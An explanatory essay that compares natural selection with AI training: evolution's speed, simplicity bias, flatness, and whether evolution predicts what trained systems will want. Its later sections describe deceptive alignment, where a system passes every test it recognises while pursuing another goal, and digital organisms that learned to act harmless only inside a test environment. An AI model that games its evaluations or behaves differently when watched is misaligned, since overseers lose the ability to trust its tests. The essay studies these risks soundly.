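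Cotra's figure could be far too high even for a search that starts from nothing. Most of the animals it counts were under little selection for intelligence, and a gradient provides much more information per trial than mutation and selection do. The figure could also be too low, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, a problem Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. If only one suitable planet in a million produces intelligence, an engineer who repeated the process should expect to need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations.

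Yudkowsky illustrates one consequence of their analysis with lock-picking. Suppose someone has two hours to open two locks, one of which takes ten hours on average and the other a hundred. Only about one attempt in 500 succeeds. In the successful attempts, each lock takes about forty minutes on average, with forty minutes left over, so a person who sees only the successes can't tell from the times which lock was harder.

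The same reasoning suggests that very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread out over Earth's history. The fifty million years between mouse-like ancestors and humans are probably too short to contain one, let alone the few million years of hominid evolution. Observer selection is therefore a much bigger problem for Cotra's total than for Yudkowsky's argument about brains. A step that was very unlikely for evolution could still be easy for an engineer, as the rotating wheel was.

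### Lenski's bacteria

The clearest measurements of evolution's speed come from a laboratory experiment. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Each day, his team moves a hundredth of every population into a fresh flask with the same limited supply of glucose. The transferred bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes between six and seven generations. The team also freezes samples, so it can thaw an ancestor and compete it against its descendants.

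Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that fitness over 50,000 generations followed a power law:

fitness = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here t is the number of generations, and the ancestor's fitness is 1. With values close to the published fit, b = 0.005 and a = 0.095, fitness reaches about 1.45 after 10,000 generations and 1.69 after 50,000. Fitness therefore rises nearly twice as much in the first 10,000 generations as in the next 40,000. The curve has no upper limit, but after the early generations, each further gain of about 24 per cent takes ten times as long as the last.

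Wiser and colleagues attribute the slowdown to two effects. A beneficial mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit, and because these bacteria do not recombine, good mutations in separate lineages compete. AI developers can avoid much of the second effect by combining ideas, but the first could apply to any design that approaches its best form.

Fisher's geometric model, published in 1930, shows why improvements also become rarer. It represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits, at a distance d from the optimum, the best possible combination of traits. A mutation moves the point a short distance r in a random direction and helps only if the point ends up closer to the optimum. The fraction of mutations that help is approximately the share of a bell curve that lies more than r√n / (2d) standard deviations above the mean.

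| Traits | Distance from the optimum | Length of mutation | Beneficial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 400 | 10 | 1 | 16% |

A mutation of a given size is less likely to help when an organism is closer to the optimum or when more traits must all be right. Smaller mutations would help more often, but each success would bring a smaller gain.

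### Whether AI design slows in the same way

Training runs show diminishing returns like those of the bacteria. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computation used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, cutting the error by 10 per cent takes about eight times as much computation.

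But AI developers keep increasing their spending, while Lenski keeps his populations and their food supply the same size. If each tenfold increase in computation brings the same improvement, and computation grows tenfold every two years, progress is steady even though each step takes ten times as much computation as the last. Progress would slow if spending stopped growing.

Fisher's model is a less obvious match for AI design, because engineers and language models don't choose changes at random. Someone who knows roughly where the optimum lies can move towards it even when there are many dimensions. The optimum also moves, for example when developers who have nearly solved one benchmark turn to harder tasks, or when a new kind of chip makes a previously bad architecture worth using.

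Hominids were in a similar position, because their environment included other hominids who were also becoming cleverer. Lenski deliberately kept the conditions in his flasks the same, which may explain much of the difference between the two records. Even there, a sudden gain from one resource followed a long slowdown in gains from another. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to consume citrate, a chemical in the flasks that the others couldn't use, and then grew several times larger.

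### What the measurements of AI progress show

The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes with 50 per cent success. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 (a 3.6-fold increase each year) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). METR later corrected its recent values downwards by up to 20 per cent, and other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time nearer to four months, which would be an eightfold increase each year.

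METR's tasks are now too short to follow the trend much further. In 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, but it has since climbed at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year, reaching 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Progress on the index seems to have sped up once and then held fairly steady, rather than slowing as it did in Lenski's bacteria or accelerating continuously. However, the index's units are arbitrary, so steady gains in points could correspond to either slowing or accelerating gains in capability.

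These trends also can't show whether improvement is becoming easier or harder, because computing power, spending and the number of researchers all grew too. Evidence from inside AI companies is more relevant to self-design. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace.

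Those two findings are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work had previously taken 26 per cent of the time, and Claude now did it instantly, the whole project would take 74 per cent as long and go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half of the work to double the pace this way. Both calculations assume that Claude's share takes no time, which cannot be true of work that includes training runs.

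### Training runs instead of generations

Generation time limits how fast organisms evolve, and the time needed to build and test a change similarly limits AI design. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes go through about 26,000 generations a year, while a developer whose full-sized training runs each take three months can complete only four in sequence. AI progress has still been much faster because each round contains many deliberate improvements, and developers test most of them on smaller models first.

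OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, according to the GPT-4 technical report, which Pope quotes. A developer can run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of full size with the same computation as one large run. But small experiments won't reveal changes that work only at full size, and changes that help in small experiments may stop helping as the model grows.

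Faster thinking doesn't remove this delay. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with six spent on planning, writing code and studying the results and four on running experiments. AI researchers who do the first part ten times as fast finish in 4.6 days, so the project goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if they thought infinitely fast, the experiments would take four days.

Yudkowsky recognises limits of this kind, giving the example of astronomers who think twice as fast and become twice as frustrated about waiting for a telescope. He also argues that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains were the main delay. Once experiments become the main delay instead, AI researchers would work on shortening them. They might write more efficient training code, stop unpromising runs early, or answer questions from existing data. If better judgement let them skip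 half the experiments in the ten-day project, the running time would fall from four days to two.

More chips can also shorten the wait, up to a point. A developer with twice as many chips can test twice as many independent ideas at once, but an idea that depends on the result of an earlier test still has to wait for it. Evolution has the same restriction. Yudkowsky points out that selection can't favour a gene that is useful only alongside another gene until the other has become common, however large the population is.

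## Do evolution and training favour the same kinds of solution?

Evolution and training both tend to produce simple solutions, and under some conditions both favour solutions that still work after small random changes. A search's direction depends on both which variants arise and which survive. As the beak example showed, selection moves a population much further in directions where it already varies. The supply of variants can matter even more for new forms, because selection can't favour a form that has never appeared.

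### Why simple outcomes are common

A single artificial neuron shows how the supply can be uneven. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. If the weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. There are also 16 possible rules for assigning yes or no to the four combinations of inputs.

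| Rule | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always no | 12 |
| Always yes | 4 |
| Eleven other rules, such as "yes if both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| Three other rules, such as "yes if exactly one input is 1" | 0 |

A randomly chosen setting produces one of the two constant rules 59 per cent of the time. Researchers call this kind of imbalance simplicity bias.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found the same pattern in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Such a network has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each rule appeared. A curve fitted to their counts puts the probability of the most common rule at about 1.1 per cent, and the estimated probabilities span 39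 orders of magnitude. All the common rules had short descriptions. In the theory behind the result, the upper limit on a rule's probability falls by a constant factor with each extra unit of complexity.

However, there are far more complex rules than simple ones. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions, so complex rules would still dominate if the bias towards simple ones were weak. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the bias is strong enough to cancel this growth. This bias helps a network on new data only if the task also has a simple structure. The network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied generalised badly when they trained it on complex rules.

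Genes can have a similar bias because they are more like instructions for building an organism than a picture of it. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle et al., 2022) illustrates this with monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with M keys, the chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkeys type, they can produce "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character program, which has a chance of 1 in M²¹.

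They tested the idea with simulated square tiles that stick together according to rules in a genome, as a simple model of how proteins assemble. Every shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the evolving populations, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection could not have caused this bias, since all the shapes had equal fitness. The frequencies closely matched those from decoding random genomes without evolution.

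Evidence from real molecules also supports this. RNA strands 30 letters long could fold into about three million different structures, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them. How often each structure appears among random sequences predicts how often it appears in the database fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71.

Natural molecules don't all have equal fitness, so selection may also have contributed to their simplicity. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that the best solution to a problem with simple physical constraints is often simple itself. A soap bubble has no genome, but it is round because a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume. The tile simulations are therefore better evidence than the molecules for a bias in which variants arise.

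### How a common form can beat a fitter one

Such a bias can outweigh differences in fitness. Suppose a simple form arises by mutation 1,000 times as often as a complex one, but raises fitness by 1 per cent, while the complex form raises it by 10 per cent. By the approximation used for fitness valleys, each new simple mutant has about a 2 per cent chance of taking over, and each complex one about 20 per cent. The simple form is still 100 times as likely to take over first. Schaper and Louis described this effect in 2014 and called it the "arrival of the frequent". The complex form could replace the simple one later, but a fitness valley between them might prevent it.

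This argument applies mainly to new forms. When many genes each have a small effect on a trait, as with beak length, a population already contains plenty of variation in both directions, so Johnston and colleagues say the bias may be weak. The bias is also harder to demonstrate in whole organisms than in molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a short list of genes, but these are a very simplified model of how bodies develop.

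### Trained networks and randomly chosen ones

If evolution often finds the solutions that random genomes produce most often, gradient descent might likewise find the solutions that random weights produce most often. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on small image and text tasks. In one experiment, they trained a network up to a million times, each time from new random weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 new images.

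They then estimated the result of drawing weights at random until a network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. Nobody could carry out that search, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers to the 100 new images. Only a few tens of them accounted for 90 per cent of the results, and they were the same ones for gradient descent and random sampling. The error rates were also similar, at 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Switching to Adam or another variant of gradient descent made only a small difference.

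This suggests that much of the direction of training comes from the map between weights and behaviour, and less from the gradient. Simulated evolution also tends to follow its map, so the two methods might find similar solutions if they searched the same map. Neither experiment compared them on the same map, but Valle Pérez and colleagues note that networks trained without gradients also generalise well.

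Training and random sampling agreed less when the map from parameters to functions favoured particular solutions less strongly. After Mingard and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones, the trained networks made errors on 13.4 per cent of new images, compared with 5.8 per cent for random sampling. Only 24 per cent of the training results were sets of answers that random sampling also found.

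Other researchers have found that gradient descent has a larger influence on generalisation. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) sampled actual networks at random until they found ones that fitted the training data. These generalised worse than networks trained by gradient descent. Widening the networks improved generalisation for the trained networks but not for the randomly sampled ones. Added depth affected both similarly, so Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture.

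Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that random sampling can do worse than gradient descent in a simplified problem. The task is to use a few measurements to reconstruct a table of numbers that has a simple underlying pattern. For example, each person's rating of a film might be the film's quality multiplied by that person's enthusiasm. The network represents the table as a product of layers of weights. As the layers get wider, a random network that fits the measurements eventually predicts the rest of the table no better than one chosen without using the measurements. As the network gets deeper, random sampling improves until its predictions are nearly perfect. Gradient descent does well in both cases.

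The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because finding a random network that fits many more would take too long. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied an intermediate range of 30 to 600 examples, using networks in which every weight was either −1 or 1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid levels of accuracy it has visited often, so it can estimate the frequency of even very rare networks. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the number of examples grew.

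That makes sense, because fewer rules fit a larger set of examples, so the search method has less effect on which rule is found. But all these experiments concern networks that fit their training data exactly or nearly so, which language models usually don't, so they don't show that the gradient has almost no influence on large language models. They also compare answers on simple tasks, which provides little evidence about any goals a system might learn.

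### Simple for a genome and simple for a network

Evolution and training may favour different solutions even if both favour simplicity. A genome can use one set of instructions to build many similar body parts, so repeating a part takes little extra genetic information. In a plain neural network, every copy of a detector has its own weights, and training has to set them separately. Engineers can make the copies share weights, as they do in many image recognition systems, so that the network needs only one set of weights for a repeated pattern, much as a genome needs only one set of instructions.

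Other design choices change the simplicity bias too. Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined networks with random weights and found that the bias depends on components such as ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input), residual connections and layer normalisation, so not all neural networks have it. With other components, they could build networks that favour rules of any level of complexity.

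A design search can therefore change the direction of weight training without changing the gradient. The search also has its own bias, which comes from whatever proposes the designs. When a language model proposes them, it suggests familiar techniques most often, as it did in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. A "simple" design is then closer to one that is common in the training data than to one that is short.

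### Survival of the flattest

Simple solutions also tend to resist mutation. If many settings produce the same behaviour, a random change to one of those settings is more likely to give another that behaves the same way. In the single neuron above, changing one of the three numbers at random leaves the "always no" rule intact 61 per cent of the time and the "always yes" rule 33 per cent of the time. Eleven rules have only one setting each, so any such change destroys them.

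Selection can strengthen this tendency. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) demonstrated this with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, they evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one of each pair mutating four times as often as the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its high-mutation counterpart. When these programs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough.

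Suppose that program A makes three copies of itself per round and program B makes two. A mutation ruins A's copy 80 per cent of the time but B's only 30 per cent of the time. If each copy has U mutations on average, the number of working copies per round is

A: 3 × e^(−0.8U)  B: 2 × e^(−0.3U)

| Average mutations per copy | Working copies of A | Working copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 1.72 |
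| 2 | 0.61 | 1.10 |

A outcompetes B when there are fewer than about 0.8 mutations per copy, and B outcompetes A when there are more. On a graph of fitness, A is on a tall, narrow peak and B is on a lower, flatter one.

Evolution strategies have the same preference for a similar reason. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that the method improves the average score of the perturbed copies, not the score of the network in the middle. Near a peak, that average is approximately

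average score of copies ≈ score at the peak − ½ × σ² × total curvature

where σ is the size of the perturbations. Suppose that one network scores 90 per cent with a total curvature of 60, and another scores 85 per cent with a curvature of 10. With σ at 0.1, their copies average 60 and 80 per cent, so the method prefers the flatter peak. With σ at 0.01, the averages are 89.7 and 84.95 per cent, and it prefers the taller one. The size of the perturbations therefore has the same role as the mutation rate in the digital organisms.

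Lehman and colleagues also found the difference in practice when they compared networks that controlled a simulated walking humanoid. Networks trained by an evolution strategy were much more resistant to random changes in their weights than those trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning.

Random batches of data make the steps of ordinary gradient descent noisy, even though it doesn't deliberately perturb the weights. Some researchers think this noise pushes it out of narrow valleys in the error surface. Mingard and colleagues cite experiments in which smaller, noisier batches led to flatter minima and improved generalisation by up to 5 per cent. They treat this as a small adjustment, because networks trained with much less noise still generalise fairly well.

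Using flatness to explain generalisation also has a problem, because networks that compute the same function generalise equally well but can differ greatly in flatness. The two-weight network from the first section multiplies its input by both weights, so weights of 2 and 2.5 give the same answers as weights of 20 and 0.25. For an input of 2, both networks output 10. Adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output to 10.4 in the first network and to 14 in the other, so the first is much flatter. Flatness still matters to an evolution strategy or a mutating population, because it determines how many of the altered copies work.

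Flat directions may also explain why the evolution strategy in Abdi and colleagues' study moved the weights so far and damaged some of the model's earlier abilities. A weight that doesn't affect the new task can drift even if an old ability depends on it. So even when perturbing a model's weights hardly affects its performance on one task, it may damage other abilities. Cave fish lost their sight in a partly similar way, because selection no longer removed mutations that damaged their eyes.

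### Generalisation in oversized systems

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026), the biologist Steven Frank uses results from machine learning to make a prediction about evolution. His argument starts from the finding that making a large network even larger can reduce its error on new data. Suppose that someone fits a curve to ten noisy measurements. A curve with three adjustable numbers may miss the pattern, while one with ten can pass through every point but may swing wildly between them. A model with a thousand can fit the ten points in many ways, and training often finds a smooth one, although statisticians used to expect models this large to do even worse. As the number of adjustable numbers increases, the error on new data falls, rises to a peak near ten and then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent.

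Frank treats the connections that regulate an organism's genes as adjustable numbers and its history of selection as training data. He predicts that organisms with more complex regulation will cope better with environments unlike any in their past. Yeast should therefore generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. Older regulatory circuits should also generalise better than recent ones, because double descent can occur during learning as well as with increasing model size.

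The paper contains no new data, and the prediction depends partly on the earlier dispute about gradients. Frank argues that large systems find smooth solutions because gradient-based learning favours them and because they occupy larger regions of the space of possible settings. The size of the regions should matter to natural selection too, but a bias that comes from the gradient may not carry over, particularly when mutations are large.

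Testing the prediction would also be difficult. An older circuit has usually been exposed to more environments than a newer one, so it might perform better because fewer conditions are new to it. Nobody has a clear way to count the data points in a history of selection, so it is hard to tell whether a bacterium's genome is already past the peak.

### Speciation

A population can also split into two species, which a single training run cannot do. Suppose an island has enough small seeds to feed 100 birds and enough large seeds to feed another 100, and medium beaks handle both badly. If 150 birds have small beaks and 50 have large ones, each small-beaked bird gets two-thirds of the food it needs, while the large-beaked birds have twice as much as they need. The rarer type leaves more offspring until the numbers even out, so selection maintains both types.

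Populations become separate species if they stop interbreeding, which happens most easily when a barrier such as the sea separates them. Each population then accumulates genes that work well with the rest of its own genes. Selection never acts on combinations of genes from different populations, so hybrids may eventually be infertile or fail to develop. Networks trained from different random weights are similarly incompatible, as the attempts to cross them showed.

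A training run adjusts a single set of weights. If two very different solutions would work equally well, the run normally settles on one, and a solution gains no advantage from being rare. A network can still contain specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, a small router sends each piece of text to a few of the network's many parts, which can learn different things. But training adjusts all the parts to improve one shared score, and the developer keeps or discards them together.

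Design searches can preserve several lineages, as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine do with their archives. Their variety depends on rules people wrote for choosing parents and keeping candidates. On the island, variety among the birds persists without such rules because the rarer ones have more to eat.

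## Does human evolution predict what trained systems will want?

Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want something else. It doesn't show how often this happens or which goals would result. People apply the example to AI because developers can't write a goal directly into a network's weights. They can only train the network on a score and see how it behaves.

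### The inclusive-fitness argument

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection kept or discarded genes only according to how well they spread.
2. It produced people who want food, status and sex rather than copies of their genes, and who use contraception.
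3. Training also keeps or discards changes only according to a score.
4. A trained system may therefore acquire goals that differ from its training score, and pursue them at the score's expense when circumstances change.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the first detailed technical version of the evolutionary comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by some objective. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. In the comparison, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent and the human brain to the mesa-optimiser. Plants are not optimisers in this sense because they only follow rules set by selection.

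The two searches fit together as follows:

chosen weights = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the behaviour π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here O_base is the training score, O_mesa is the goal inside a network with weights θ, and π_θ is the network's behaviour. O_mesa appears only in the second line, so training can affect it only through behaviour.

Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in a thousand mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both get a perfect score. If the next maze has a blue door and a red chair, the agent that seeks red things will walk to the chair. Its abilities carry over to the new maze, but it pursues a goal the developer didn't want.

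Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a substitute goal, or proxy, might do better in training than the real goal. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about avoiding pain makes that calculation unnecessary. A proxy can also take less information to specify, because early humans could sense food and pain directly but had no information about DNA.

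Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but didn't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more heavily on the analogy with evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For". In an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they concede that the two processes differ in important ways. AI systems learn from human text and artificial tasks, whereas our ancestors had to cooperate, compete and find mates in small groups. Natural selection also had to act through the genome, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly.

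Yudkowsky and Soares think these differences make friendly AI less likely. Our ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when lying was safe, and a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, so it could produce one that sounds honest without caring about honesty.

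But the extra room could also help developers. A network that has read a great deal of human writing can represent what its users want, while no early human could represent genetic fitness. This difference makes human evolution a worse guide to AI goals, but it doesn't show that those goals will be worse.

### Whether selection aims at fitness

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala (2023) disputes the first step. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for a light colour. The light version of a colour gene starts at 60 per cent of all copies. The breeder breeds from all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one, and 8 of the 16 with none, which raises the light version to 67.5 per cent. The light version therefore had about 1.4 times the fitness of the dark one, but this figure only measures how strongly the breeder selected for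 lightness. Lightness was the target, not fitness.

The traits that natural selection favours also change. Soot from factories gave dark moths an advantage in some English cities, which they lost when the air became cleaner. Sotala argues that people still pursue many of the things selection favoured at some point, such as caring for their children. Developers who reward the same behaviour throughout training should therefore expect the system to keep pursuing it.

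The weakness in this argument is that a constant score doesn't guarantee constant selection for the intended trait. In the red-door mazes, the score never changed, but training favoured seeking red things just as strongly as seeking doors. If fitness only measures which traits are being selected, so does a training score, and the developer still has to find out which traits those are.

### Contraception and eight billion people

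Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of humans abandoning what selection favoured. People limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Selection may therefore have produced people who weigh having children against other things, and modern parents may be doing the same with different advantages and drawbacks.

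A stronger example is how little effort people make to spread their genes even when it would be easy. In *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing all disease and leaving the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it. If so, DNA matters to parents mainly as a way to have the healthy children they want.

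Jacob Cannell accepts that few people consciously pursue fitness but denies that evolution therefore failed to align humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that alignment should be judged by the fitness humans achieved, which exceeds that of a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, he would expect the fossil record to contain clever species that died out soon after inventing technology. He acknowledges that observer selection affects this evidence.

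Commenters reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not increase the total population. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone's offspring fall by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of the population that carries it. The gene will spread, because carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone has it, each animal leaves 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. Selection therefore does not simply favour large populations.

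Cannell answers that species and groups compete too, so a gene that damages its whole species may eventually disappear with it. TekhneMakre, his opponent in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, thinks competition between genes within a species accounts for nearly all of human design. TekhneMakre also argues that the growth in population, and so in copies of human DNA, was partly a by-product of farming and medicine, which people developed for their own reasons.

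By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer thinks it makes sense to say that evolution has a goal that humans could be misaligned with. The argument still holds, because it only requires that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced minds that pursue another.

Cannell's figures show that proxies can serve the original criterion very well for a long time, so they are better evidence about the consequences of such a gap than about whether it exists. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims that people often conflate. He hopes nobody disputes that humans trade fitness off against other things. He considers it more controversial that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. Human evolution supports the first claim directly, but the second also depends on what else the AI wants and how much power it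 has.

### Evolution or a single lifetime

Pope objects to the third step. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he applies Byrnes's comparison between training and a human lifetime to values. He argues that if we already know a person's reward circuits, learning rules and experiences, we learn nothing more about their values from their evolutionary history.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. A learning system starts out largely blank, and a mostly hardwired steering system supplies the rewards that train it.

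| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Weights |
| What drives the change | Reproductive success | Rewards such as food and approval, and errors in prediction | The training score |
| Effect on the mind | Indirect, through growth and learning | Direct | Direct |
| Examples | One human species | Billions of people | Many models |

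Pope adds that evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness, because selection needs variation and no early human had the concept. According to *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness*, the basic ideas did not appear until Mendel's work on genetics in the 1860s and Hamilton's on inclusive fitness in the 1960s. A language model, by contrast, trains on text about honesty and kindness from the start.

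This explains why nobody evolved to value fitness itself, but not why people have so many other strong desires. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, and a desire for as many as possible would have been a much better proxy for fitness than a desire for status or comfort. Selection still didn't make it the dominant human motive, which suggests that having a concept of something makes it possible to value it but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

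Pope's preferred comparison also contains a gap between reward and what people value. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed a member of their family. They have learned to value the family member, and reward was only part of how they learned it.

The lifetime comparison is more useful for predicting which goals to expect. Pope gives the example of someone who grew up with dogs and was fond of them. That person probably wouldn't want a future without dogs, even after becoming far more powerful. If AI training works similarly, a system's goals should resemble what it was rewarded for pursuing. However, a system that has never had a body or a family might generalise from those rewards very differently than a person would.

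When he wrote the post, Pope gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight and evolution about 4 per cent in predicting how a system's values relate to its training. The rest went to other evidence, including experiments on AI systems. He later added that he had shifted a lot of weight towards those experiments.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to dismissing evolution altogether. It argues that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, people would surely have treated that as good news about AI, so the opposite result must be at least slightly bad news.

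How much the human case should worry us about AI training depends on how surprising it was. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training usually produces a serious gap between what it selects for and what the system wants, and that it rarely does. They might give evolution a 95 per cent chance of producing such a gap in the first case and an 80 per cent chance in the second, which is still high because early humans had no concept of fitness. Observing the gap then raises the probability of the first case from 50 to only 54 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that an observation can be evidence and still change a belief very little.

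The response makes a more worrying point about Pope's own comparison. If a system's values depend on the details of its training, reassuring results from one model may not apply to the next, which developers will train on different data with different methods.

### Developers who check their work

Developers can test a system in unusual situations, study its internal workings and train it again if they find an unwanted desire. Nobody examined early humans this way or changed their environment to remove such desires. Dog breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection in this respect, because breeders can choose for temperament directly and stop breeding from animals that bite.

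Pope thinks developers would have to be remarkably careless to repeat what evolution did. They would need to create an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. According to the response to his post, such extreme conditions aren't necessary, and it's enough that the outer process fails to control the inner one.

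The response's example is human culture, which selection does correct, since groups with very few children tend to shrink. Celibate religious communities, for instance, stayed small. But this correction takes generations, and it has become less effective as cultural change has sped up. Developers can correct AI systems far faster than selection corrects cultures, but AI systems may also change far faster than cultures do.

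Tests can also fail because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons behave identically there, however often the developer watches. To tell them apart, the developer has to think of disconnecting the button. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and satisfies it only as a means to some other goal. Such a system might behave well in every test it recognised.

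### Two cases from digital evolution

Systems can defeat a test without understanding it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers whose simulated organisms surprised them. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with self-copying programs like those in the survival-of-the-flattest experiments. He wanted to study mutation without letting the programs evolve to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than their parents.

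Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one, but the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing programs that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

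In the other case, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks in the 1990s. He wanted them to walk, so he scored their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that reached a high speed by falling over. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

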